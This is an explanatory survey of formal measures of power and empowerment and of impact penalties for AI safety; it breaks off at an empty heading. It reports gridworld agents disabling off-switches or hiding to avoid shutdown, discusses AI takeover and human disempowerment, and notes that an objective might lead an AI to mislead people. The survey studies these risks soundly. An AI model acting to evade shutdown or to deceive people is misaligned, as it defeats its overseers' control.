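For example, when a one-metre pendulum hangs, gravity pulls it back after a push, but when it stands upright, gravity makes the displacement grow. Half a second after the same small push, the upright pendulum has moved about 2.3 times as far from its original path as the hanging one. If the signal-to-noise power ratio is 3 for the hanging pendulum, it is about 15.7 for the upright one, so empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 2 bits.

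Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general method in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. They predict the path the system would take without control, calculate how small pushes would change it, and apply water-filling to the result. Their simulated motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly. With a horizon of only half a second, it swung the pendulum back and forth until it stood upright after about 13 seconds, then held it there with tiny corrections. The same method balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. The controller had the equations of motion in both cases, and the method assumes its pushes are weak.

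The calculation also connects empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby paths separate. If the agent acts only once and the horizon is very long, the calculation reduces to the rate of separation in the directions the agent can push. Empowerment-seeking controllers therefore tend to move the system into unstable states, where a small effort has a large effect, and keep it from falling.

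### Predictive information

Sensitivity to actions is only one kind of order an agent might look for. Another is predictive information, which is how much past sensor readings reveal about future ones:

I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past).

*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) describes the first term as the diversity of future readings and the second as their unpredictability. A blank wall and pure static both score 0, since the wall never varies and the static can't be predicted.

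Predictive information can be high when empowerment is zero, and vice versa. For example, a tram runs round a loop of 16 stops and never lets anyone off. Over a long ride, a passenger sees all the stops equally often, and each stop determines the next, so predictive information is 4 bits. Empowerment is 0 because nothing the passenger does affects the route. If someone instead has a dial with 16 settings and picks one at random every minute, empowerment is 4 bits and predictive information is 0.

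If this person instead moved the dial forward one place each minute, predictive information would rise to 4 bits and empowerment would stay the same. This is because empowerment depends on what the agent could do from its current state, whereas predictive information depends on how the agent behaves. An agent therefore maximises predictive information by behaving in varied but orderly ways.

Pursuing either quantity can leave an agent without the information it needs. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes an agent that has to predict a final state and overwrites it with a value it already knows, so it predicts perfectly but learns nothing about the original. Another agent, which maximises empowerment, picks a distractor with many settings and learns no more than the first.

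### Free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues proposed the free energy principle as an account of perception and action in the brain. Living things survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so they have to avoid observations that are very unlikely for their kind, such as a fish sensing air around it. The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o), where p(o) is its probability under the creature's model of the world. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory replaces it with variational free energy, which equals the surprise plus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs about what caused the observation. Variational free energy is not the same quantity as free energy in thermodynamics.

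Suppose you think rain and dry weather are equally likely, and you would hear dripping with probability 3/4 if it rained and 1/4 if it didn't. The overall probability of hearing dripping is then 1/2, so hearing it carries 1 bit of surprise. If you hear dripping and still think the chance of rain is 1/2, free energy is 1.21 bits. If you raise your estimate to 3/4, as you should, free energy falls to 1 bit. No change of belief can reduce it further, but you could act so that you hear something less surprising next time. Active inference is the theory that agents reduce free energy both by updating their beliefs and by acting.

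To choose between plans, an agent in this theory compares their expected free energy and favours the lowest:

G = −E[log₂ P(o)] − I(s; o).

P(o) is high for observations the agent prefers, so the first term is low when a plan is likely to lead to them. The second term is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects an observation under that plan to reveal about the hidden state s.

Information gain is the term that most resembles empowerment. It equals H(o) − H(o | s), while empowerment is the largest value of H(o) − H(o | a), where o is the observation, s the state and a the action. Both favour varied observations, but information gain subtracts the uncertainty left once the state is known, while empowerment subtracts the uncertainty left once the action is known. The difference matters when the variety comes from chance, as with a screen that shows one of 16 pictures at random.

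| | Predictive information | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram loop with 16 stops | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Screen with 16 random pictures | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Dial with 16 settings, turned at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The information gain is for one step of a given plan, when the agent knows how the tram, screen and dial work. It is 0 for the dial because an agent that has chosen a setting already knows what it will see.

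*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) argues that empowerment and active inference are both forms of constrained entropy maximization, and quotes an earlier claim that empowerment is the special case in which all plans are equally risky. Risk is how far the expected observations depart from the preferred ones. Expected free energy can also be written as risk plus H(o | s). The second term is 0 in all three rows of the table, since a clear view leaves no doubt about the state. If risk were also equal, the agent would have no preference among the tram, the screen and the dial, so the claim needs further assumptions.

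A better-supported link is that knowledge can create control. An agent that can toggle a lamp gains control of it by checking whether it is on. *Active Inference* (2026) hypothesizes more generally that exploration which reduces uncertainty leads to states of higher empowerment, and that designers therefore needn't add empowerment as a separate objective. This works for the lamp because the agent can change the thing it was uncertain about. Looking at the screen of random pictures also reduces uncertainty but gives the agent no control.

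### One framework, several motivations

Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, took active inference apart to see which pieces depend on one another. Their agent works in three stages:

1. It updates its beliefs from what it has sensed and done, and predicts the future readings and hidden states for every possible sequence of actions.
2. A motivation function turns each set of predictions into a score.
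3. It picks a sequence, either the one with the highest score or at random with a bias towards high scores, and takes the first action.

Expected free energy is used only in the second stage. Biehl and colleagues show that empowerment, predictive information or the information gained about how the world works can replace it without changing the rest. With the same beliefs and predictions, an agent that likes all observations equally would watch the screen under expected free energy but go to the dial under empowerment. Empowerment needs a longer forecast, though, because the agent must predict both where its next few actions lead and what it could do from there.

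If the motivations are interchangeable, evidence that brains update their beliefs as active inference describes is not evidence that they minimise expected free energy. Two motivations can also differ even when they share a term. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) derives an empowerment-like quantity by reversing the sign of a term that the agent minimises as part of free energy.

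### Causal entropic forces

In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour might come from a physical tendency to keep many futures open. They considered all the random paths a system could take from its present state over a fixed time, and calculated the entropy of those paths. A "causal entropic force" pushes the system towards states where this entropy is higher. In their simulations, systems driven by this force balanced a pole and used tools to solve a puzzle.

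The entropy of paths includes all randomness, whether or not an agent controls it. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues show that a version of empowerment is close to this entropy but leaves out uncontrolled noise. This version measures how much a single action at the start affects the whole path that follows.

In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) raised the more basic objection that the force should be zero in the simplest examples. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If a particle moves left or right with equal probability at each step, every step adds 1 bit, so ten steps add 10 bits wherever the particle starts. This is true even near a wall that bounces the particle back, because the step still has two equally likely results. Since the entropy is the same from every starting point, there is no force on the particle. The same holds for any system whose noise doesn't depend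 on its state, which according to Kappen includes all the published examples.

In continuous time, the entropy of paths is infinite unless it is measured against a reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify. Kappen allowed that the force might exist when part of the system is hidden, which could explain the tool puzzle result but not the pole balancing. The objection doesn't apply to empowerment, which subtracts the entropy due to noise and depends on how strongly actions affect the outcome.

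A later proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards an agent for varied actions as well as varied states. Dying ends both, so the agent has a reason to look for food. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports that, in a task where agents had to maintain their energy, this agent explored widely when its energy was above 15. At lower levels it concentrated on a few actions, much like the agents driven by expected free energy or empowerment.

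### Plasticity

In all these motivations, an agent acts on the world and the world shapes what the agent does next. Abel and colleagues call the world's influence on the agent plasticity and measure it as the directed information from observations to actions. Their definition treats agent and environment alike, since each receives one stream of symbols and produces another. An agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment over it, and vice versa. In poker, a player with more chips can make a wider range of bets, which gives that player more empowerment and the opponent more to react to.

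They also prove that, over any one period, an agent's empowerment and plasticity add up to at most the information its actions or its observations could carry, whichever is less. With two possible actions and two possible observations, this limit is 1 bit per step.

In the earlier example of the passer-by and the lamp, suppose the agent looks before its one chance to press the switch. If it always wants light, it presses exactly when the lamp is off. The first observation determines its action, so plasticity is 1 bit. The lamp always ends up on, so the action adds no information about the result, and empowerment is 0. If the agent decides at random whether it wants light, and presses when necessary, the first observation no longer predicts the press. Plasticity is then 0 and empowerment is 1 bit.

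Both agents get the lamp into the state they want every time. The trade-off therefore applies to effective empowerment, the influence an agent has when it behaves in a particular way. An agent that responds to its surroundings doesn't necessarily have less potential control. Abel and colleagues also note that the limit applies only when both quantities cover the same period, so an agent can observe first and act later. An agent far below the limit can increase both quantities at once.

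Under their definition, an agent in a world without randomness has a plasticity of 0, even if it is learning its way around for the first time. Its past actions fix everything it observes, so its observations add no information. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring how much observations influence an agent's memory or beliefs instead. An agent that has forgotten part of its history could then still learn from what it observes.

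## How do the formal measures compare with power in social science and philosophy?

A robot alone in a maze can have many bits of empowerment, but most writing about power in politics concerns what people can make one another do. Philosophers distinguish power-to, the capacity to do many things, from power-over, the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients become well enough to do more. Power-over always requires another person who is subject to it, though it need not harm them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train, with their consent and for their benefit.

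Empowerment, POWER and individual power all measure power-to. They treat other people as part of the environment, which makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. Social scientists have mostly wanted to measure power-over. Who Rules America's *studying power* quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of realising one's own will even when others resist.

### Changing what someone does

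The political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, turned power-over into a number. On his definition, a person A has power over a person B if A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. If you stand on a street corner and command the drivers to keep to the right, they will, but they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off the road has power over them. The amount of power is

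M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B responds if A acts, and p₂ is the probability if A doesn't. Dahl imagined a student who had a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, or 99% if Dahl threatened to fail him. M is then 0.98.

A's act and B's response also form a channel, whose capacity can be compared with M. The examples in this table are Dahl's, except for the weak threat, which was added.

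| | Chance of response without the act | With the act | M | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to fail the student | 1% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| President's television appeal for a tax rise | 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Weak threat | 0% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Asking a contrary son to stay at home | 100% | 0% | −1 | 1 |

Both measures are 0 when the act makes no difference, but they rank the appeal and the weak threat in opposite orders. The weak threat has the higher capacity because the response never occurs without it. The son would have stayed at home, but goes swimming because his father asked him to stay and mow the lawn. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, notes that anyone who expects such a reaction can still get their way by ordering the opposite of what they want. Capacity reflects this because it doesn't depend on which response A asked for.

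Dahl's probabilities are hard to estimate from real records. When he and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by influence, they had records of the senators' votes but not of what each had done beforehand. A senator who guessed which side would win and voted with it would have ranked near the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Empowerment avoids it in theory because it is based on what would happen if a senator voted regardless of what they had seen, but nobody can run that experiment on the Senate.

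Dahl also saw no satisfactory way to combine different kinds of power into one scale. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. To say who had more power, someone must decide how to compare attending an examination with obeying a parking limit. A count of bits gives an answer only because it treats every distinguishable response alike.

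### Winning, setting the agenda and shaping wants

The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that studies like Dahl's covered only one of three dimensions of power. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes his description of the first, which concerns who prevails in decisions where people openly disagree. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added a second in 1962 by pointing out that powerful people can keep an issue from coming to a decision. Lukes's third dimension is the power to shape what people want, so that they never object.

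Suppose a village has let Ann decide whether a field becomes a park, a school, a car park or a factory. A landowner who wants the factory could overrule her, have two of the other uses removed from the list and hope she picks the factory over the one that remains, or run a newspaper that convinces her she wants a factory.

| | Empowerment | Average best value | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
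| Landowner does nothing | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Overrules Ann | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Strikes two uses off the list | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Shapes what Ann wants | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |

All three measures register the first two methods, but they register the second only if the modeller knows about the missing uses. Someone who assumed the shortened list was complete would calculate 1 bit and see no loss. The measures also leave out why an option is missing. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik give the example of a man who can't become a footballer. He arguably loses more freedom if the state bars him because he is black than if a physical handicap prevents him, but the list of careers open to him is the same in both cases.

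None of the measures detects the third method, because none depends on what Ann actually wants. Her effective empowerment falls to 0 once she is certain to choose the factory, but it would also fall to 0 if she had reached that view on her own.

Ignoring wants also has an advantage, because people often stop wanting what they can't have, which social scientists call adaptive preference. If Ann came to care only about the two uses left on the list, a satisfaction survey would not detect the loss, but her empowerment would still be 1 bit instead of 2.

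Some manipulation can lower a person's individual power, because the measure depends on how people would pursue each goal. If the newspaper convinced Ann that the village would ignore a decision for a park, she might not choose a park even if she wanted one. Her power would then fall to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. But false beliefs can also raise individual power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI system pursuing their objective might mislead people about one another's behaviour where the truth would make those people's goals harder to attain.

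### Power in a vote

Voting indices are older than empowerment and make a person's power depend explicitly on what others do. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's 1954 index measures a voter's power by how often that voter is pivotal when voters join a motion one at a time, counting every possible order. The pivotal voter is the one whose votes bring the total to at least 51. Three voters can join in six orders. The largest shareholder is pivotal in four of them and the other two in one each, so their shares of power are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

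The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, ignores the order of the voters. It counts the combinations of the other people's votes in which a voter's own vote would decide the result. The largest shareholder decides in three of the four combinations, all except the one where both others vote no. Each of the others decides in one of four. The voters' scores are usually rescaled to add up to 1.

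| Votes held | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf, rescaled | Chance of deciding | Empowerment, others' votes unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.56 bits |
| 49 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 bits |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 bits |

The shareholder with 49 votes has no more power than the one with a single vote, because both need the largest shareholder's support, and only that, to pass a motion. If the others vote by tossing coins, a shareholder's chance of deciding the vote is also Dahl's M, with the result of the vote as the response. For the largest shareholder, voting yes raises the motion's chance of passing from 0 to 75%. Empowerment gives the same figures if shareholders know how the others will vote. Each has 1 bit when their vote decides the result and 0 when it doesn't, which averages 0.75 bits for the largest shareholder and 0.25 for each of the others.

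These chances depend on the assumption that shareholders vote by coin toss. If the shareholder with 49 votes always opposed the largest, the largest would need the support of the shareholder with one vote to pass anything. The largest shareholder's chance of deciding the vote would then fall to 0.5 and the smallest's would rise to 0.5, with the same rules and shareholdings.

Shapley–Shubik shares add up to 1, so one voter can gain only if another loses. Empowerment has no such limit. Riker described three voters who have equal influence on the result and none on one another, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3 but no power in Dahl's sense. He compared five formal definitions, found at least four different meanings among them, and doubted that a more general formula could reconcile them.

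### Counting the options on a menu

Welfare economists arrived at a count of options from axioms about freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compared menus from which a person can have any one option. They imposed three requirements:

- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
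- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

The only consistent ranking that meets all three requirements is by number of options. For example, compare a menu of tea and coffee with a menu of milk and juice. Tea alone ties with milk alone, so adding coffee to both makes tea and coffee tie with milk and coffee. Coffee alone ties with juice alone, so adding milk to both makes milk and coffee tie with milk and juice. The two original menus therefore tie. The second and third requirements then put any menu of three drinks above any menu of two. Empowerment ranks menus the same way when no chance is involved.

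Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a naive principle. The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first requirement. Someone who may only hop home on one leg and someone who may only walk home each have one option, but Sen thought it absurd to call them equally free. Being allowed to hop as well as walk also doesn't seem to add much freedom.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982 that an extra option should count only if some reasonable person would like it best. *Ranking Sets of Objects* gives their proof that this conflicts with the first requirement. On their view, adding a rotten apple to a good one leaves freedom unchanged, so the good apple alone ties with the pair. Adding a good apple to a rotten one increases freedom, so the pair beats the rotten apple alone. The good apple alone must therefore offer more freedom than the rotten apple alone, but the first requirement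 ranks them equally.

Empowerment satisfies the first requirement by assigning 0 bits to either apple alone, so adding the rotten apple to the good one raises it by a full bit. Adding the rotten apple doesn't raise POWER if every reward function in the average gives that apple less reward than the good one. But POWER then ranks the good apple alone above the rotten one alone, which violates the first requirement.

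Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, count only essential options, those whose removal would reduce freedom. To compare two menus, they pool them and count how many of the pool's essential options each contains. The resulting rankings can form a cycle. Suppose nobody would take a bruised apple when a good one was available, but people might make any other choice among apples and pears. Three bruised apples then rank above two pears by 3 to 2, and the two pears rank above one good apple by 2 to 1. But the good apple ranks above the three bruised ones by 1 to 0, because bruised apples aren't essential when a good one is in the pool. An AI system told to move to the higher-ranked menu would keep switching among the three.

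### Capabilities

Sen's broader proposal, the capability approach, judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Heitzig and Potham took the idea behind individual power from this approach, but not Sen's view that some options matter more than others. If walking home and hopping home are separate goals, their formula gives the same score, 0 bits, to a person who can only walk and a person who can only hop.

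They mention weighting each goal by the probability that the person has it. With a weight of 0.99 on walking and 0.01 on hopping, the walker scores log₂ 0.99, or −0.01 bits, and the hopper −6.6. This meets Sen's objection to measures that ignore what people want, but it brings back the problem that anyone who can change a person's wants can change their score. If the landowner's newspaper moved 97% of the weight onto the factory, ruling out the other three uses would lower Ann's score by only 0.04 bits.

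### The master who never interferes

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. A slave with a kindly master may always do as they please, but only because the master lets them. Pettit calls this domination, and it depends on what the master could do, whether or not the master ever does it.

Suppose a servant can go to any of eight places each day, and the master could lock the door but never does. The servant has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, as much as a free person with the same eight places. Even if the master locked the door at random on one day in a hundred, the servant would still have 2.97 bits. Empowerment, POWER and individual power do not capture the master's domination because they all use the probabilities of what will actually happen.

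One extension would be to calculate the servant's empowerment under the worst thing the master could do.

| | As the master behaves | At the master's worst |
|---|---|---|
| Free person, no master | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Servant whose master never interferes | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Servant whose master always locks the door | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The second column separates the servant from the free person. However, a strong neighbour could also lock a free person in, and if the model includes the neighbour, nearly everyone scores 0. Unlike the servant, a free person could call the police, and the neighbour would be held accountable. The worst case should therefore cover only interference that the victim couldn't prevent or contest. To identify such interference, a modeller needs to know the law and how well it works.

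You could also measure domination from the master's side. If the servant would have to obey an order to go to any of the eight places, the channel from the master's orders to the servant's location has a capacity of 3 bits. That capacity is the master's potential empowerment over the servant, even if the effective empowerment never rises above 0.

### AI empowerment and human disempowerment

Bales uses these distinctions to examine the claim that AI systems will seek power and so disempower people. The usual argument for the first half is that power helps with almost any goal, which is a point about power-to. The second half would follow at once only if the systems gained power-over. Bales separates three things that people might lose:

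- **Domination** is being under someone's illegitimate power-over. Like Pettit, Bales allows that it can exist without being exercised, but concentrates on cases where it is.
- **Incapacitation** is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales argues that such a system would have to be strong enough to control people, but not so strong that it had no use for them and nothing to fear from them. It might also get what it wanted more easily through trade than through force. Incapacitating people doesn't require these conditions, because a system that wanted unlimited resources could take what people live on without giving anyone an order. In 2024, Bales thought the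 case for such extreme goals and abilities was speculative.

Individual power comes closest to measuring incapacitation, if the list of goals includes what a decent life requires. Disenfranchisement is harder to detect. Bales imagines that people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Everyone could still reach all their everyday goals, so their scores wouldn't fall. Adding the galaxy's future to each person's list of outcomes wouldn't help either, because one person among billions has almost no control over it to begin with. The loss would show up only in a measure that treated humanity as a single agent.

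### Authority, legitimacy and the origin of wants

The policeman in Dahl's example has power because drivers recognise the uniform. A model that includes how drivers respond will assign the policeman the right number of bits, but it will assign the same number to a gunman who stands at the same junction and gets the same obedience. The formal measures can capture the effects of authority, but not the difference between authority and force. A modeller could separately count the orders people accept as rightful, but would have to identify those orders by some means outside the mathematics. Some people also accept an order as rightful only because they have never heard it questioned.

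The formation of wants is easier to add. If the state of the world includes what Ann wants, the capacity of the channel from the landowner's newspaper to her later goals can be calculated in the same way as any other. A newspaper that could make her want any of the four uses would have 2 bits of influence over her, and the same calculation would work for an AI system that gives advice. But a teacher who could interest a child in any of four subjects would also have 2 bits of influence over the child. To tell teaching from manipulation, someone would have to look at the methods and ask whether the person would still accept the influence if they knew how it worked.

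## Can limiting an AI system's own power make it safer?

A robot rewarded only for crossing a room may walk through a vase on the way, and its designers can't list every such accident in advance. An impact penalty is meant to cover the accidents they leave out. At each step the agent receives

task reward − λ · d(s; s′),

where s is the state it has brought about and s′ is a baseline state for comparison. The deviation d measures how far the two states differ in what the agent could attain or reach from them, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues rely on this weight to separate accidents from intended effects. Suppose breaking something costs 10 points. If walking through the vase saves 1 point's worth of time, the agent goes round it. If making an omelette earns 50 points, the agent still breaks the eggs.

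Turner argues for basing the penalty on abilities because designers often get a reward wrong and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked the equipment it needs. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down yet.

### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so an agent designed to preserve the options available in the starting state takes it off the belt.

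Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose a vase is about to fall off a belt and the agent earns its reward by rescuing it. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent is penalized for the difference until it puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

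The stepwise baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at just the latest step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. A vase placed on a belt is still whole one step later, so the calculation must also simulate what follows from both the actual state and the baseline, with the agent idle, to include the later breakage.

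Sometimes the designer wants the agent to offset the effects of its actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty includes the vase as soon as the door opens, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

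Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent whose impact is measured against that outcome would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define such a policy for each kind of task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always delegates to a human. Always delegating might also serve as a baseline for impact, if a person is ready to take over.

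### Penalising losses and gains

One early deviation measure was how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s. It equals γᴺ if the agent needs at least N steps to get there, where γ is the discount factor, and 0 if it can't get there. Suppose a room holds three vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight states. Without discounting, breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one state reachable, so the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875.

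Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the states with auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i if it takes action a now, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's total reward is R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by Scale(s) keeps the penalty term the same if someone multiplies every auxiliary reward by ten.

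Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, painting and fetching parts from a locked storeroom.

| Action | Attainable value, painting | Attainable value, fetching | Absolute difference | Loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the paint sprayer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Take the storeroom key | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

The scale is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner's first experiments, the penalty is 0.41 points for breaking the sprayer and 0.26 for taking the key. A loss-only penalty is the same for the sprayer and zero for the key.

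Turner penalises a robot for gains in capability as well as losses, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the robot being switched off, hiding from the technicians would improve its ability to achieve almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Some later work still penalises only losses. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with an average of the losses across several value functions.

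### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and deviation measures in small grids. Besides the sushi and vase tests, they used a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) in which the agent could push a box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all three tests when used with the stepwise baseline. The older measure failed the box test with every baseline, because both ways of moving the box were irreversible. The researchers tuned the penalty's weight for each test using a performance score that included the side effects. A designer who didn't know the side effects in advance couldn't do this.

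Turner ran AUP in five grids with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. All the penalised versions avoided trapping a crate and bumping into a person, but the other three tests separated them:

| Version | Leaves the off-switch working | Doesn't put the rescued vase back | Doesn't block a passing pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
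| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Full AUP passed every test, but it used a perfect model to look several steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the off-switch because it compared outcomes only one step ahead, and shutdown came a step too late to make much difference to that comparison. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once.

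The next test was SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned points for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Turner measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns, which had no effect on its reward. The only auxiliary reward was the output of a neural network that learned to compress each view of the board into a single number. Turner compared the agent with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty.

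| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Task reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |

The size of the benefit isn't settled even for the first task, since a separate set of runs with the same settings still produced just over half as many side effects as PPO. The tests also used the same levels as training. On the second and fourth tasks, an agent with a cruder penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP, though it earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, this agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

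### How strong should the penalty be?

In SafeLife, raising λ made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving. The gridworlds show why, because reaching the goal there ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to 0. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the agent received 1 − λ for finishing its task. This reward was 0.33 at λ = 0.67, but it was negative above λ = 1, and the agent never finished.

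Turner suggests starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range can be very narrow, so lowering λ by one step may take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. The problem gets worse in worlds where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. If moving an arm eventually changes the weather, an agent that predicts well enough to know this receives a large penalty for every movement.

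Changing the weight λ cannot correct a penalty that treats harmless and harmful effects alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. If λ is high, the system shuts down the plant, and if λ is low, it can still release the poison. The designer could add value functions that distinguish the two kinds of waste, but would then again have to specify what matters.

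*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tests a way to set the weight during operation. After each step,

λ ← λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the rate of violations the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. One violation therefore cancels nine clean steps, which keeps the long-run rate near one in ten.

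The test used a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and five copies of a smaller model scored each option for qualities such as honesty and fairness. An option's penalty was the total difference between its scores and those of the option with the fewest violations.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
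| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |

Meeting the looser target did not reduce reward, while meeting the stricter one reduced it by about a quarter. The method has to observe violations to adjust, so it suits frequent small harms better than a rare catastrophe. It also does not measure power, because it uses the smaller models' scores in place of attainable values, which nobody knows how to calculate for a language model in an open-ended setting.

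### Penalising empowerment or POWER directly

A designer could instead subtract the agent's own empowerment from its reward. Amodei and colleagues noticed that this may encourage damage. A robot that can break a vase or leave it whole has 1 bit of control over the vase. Breaking it removes that control and so lowers the penalty. Conversely, if someone nearby writes down everything the robot does, the robot's empowerment is at the maximum, even if the notes affect nothing else. Turner adds that the penalty would depend on the choice of horizon.

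Subtracting POWER has a similar effect. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is lowest when the agent has only one possible future. The agent can reach that state by switching itself off, which is safe but useless, or by destroying its other options.

Penalising changes from a baseline removes the reward for breaking the vase, but a side effect can still leave a single total unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, which destroys the vase but may leave empowerment unchanged. Similarly, if an action lowers the factory robot's attainable value for painting from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises it for fetching from 0.4 to 0.9, the average stays at 0.65. AUP adds the absolute values of the two changes, giving a penalty of 1.0. For any given set of goals, its penalty is at least as large as the change in the total, so it limits gains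 in average attainable value as well as swaps between goals.

### Power through helpers

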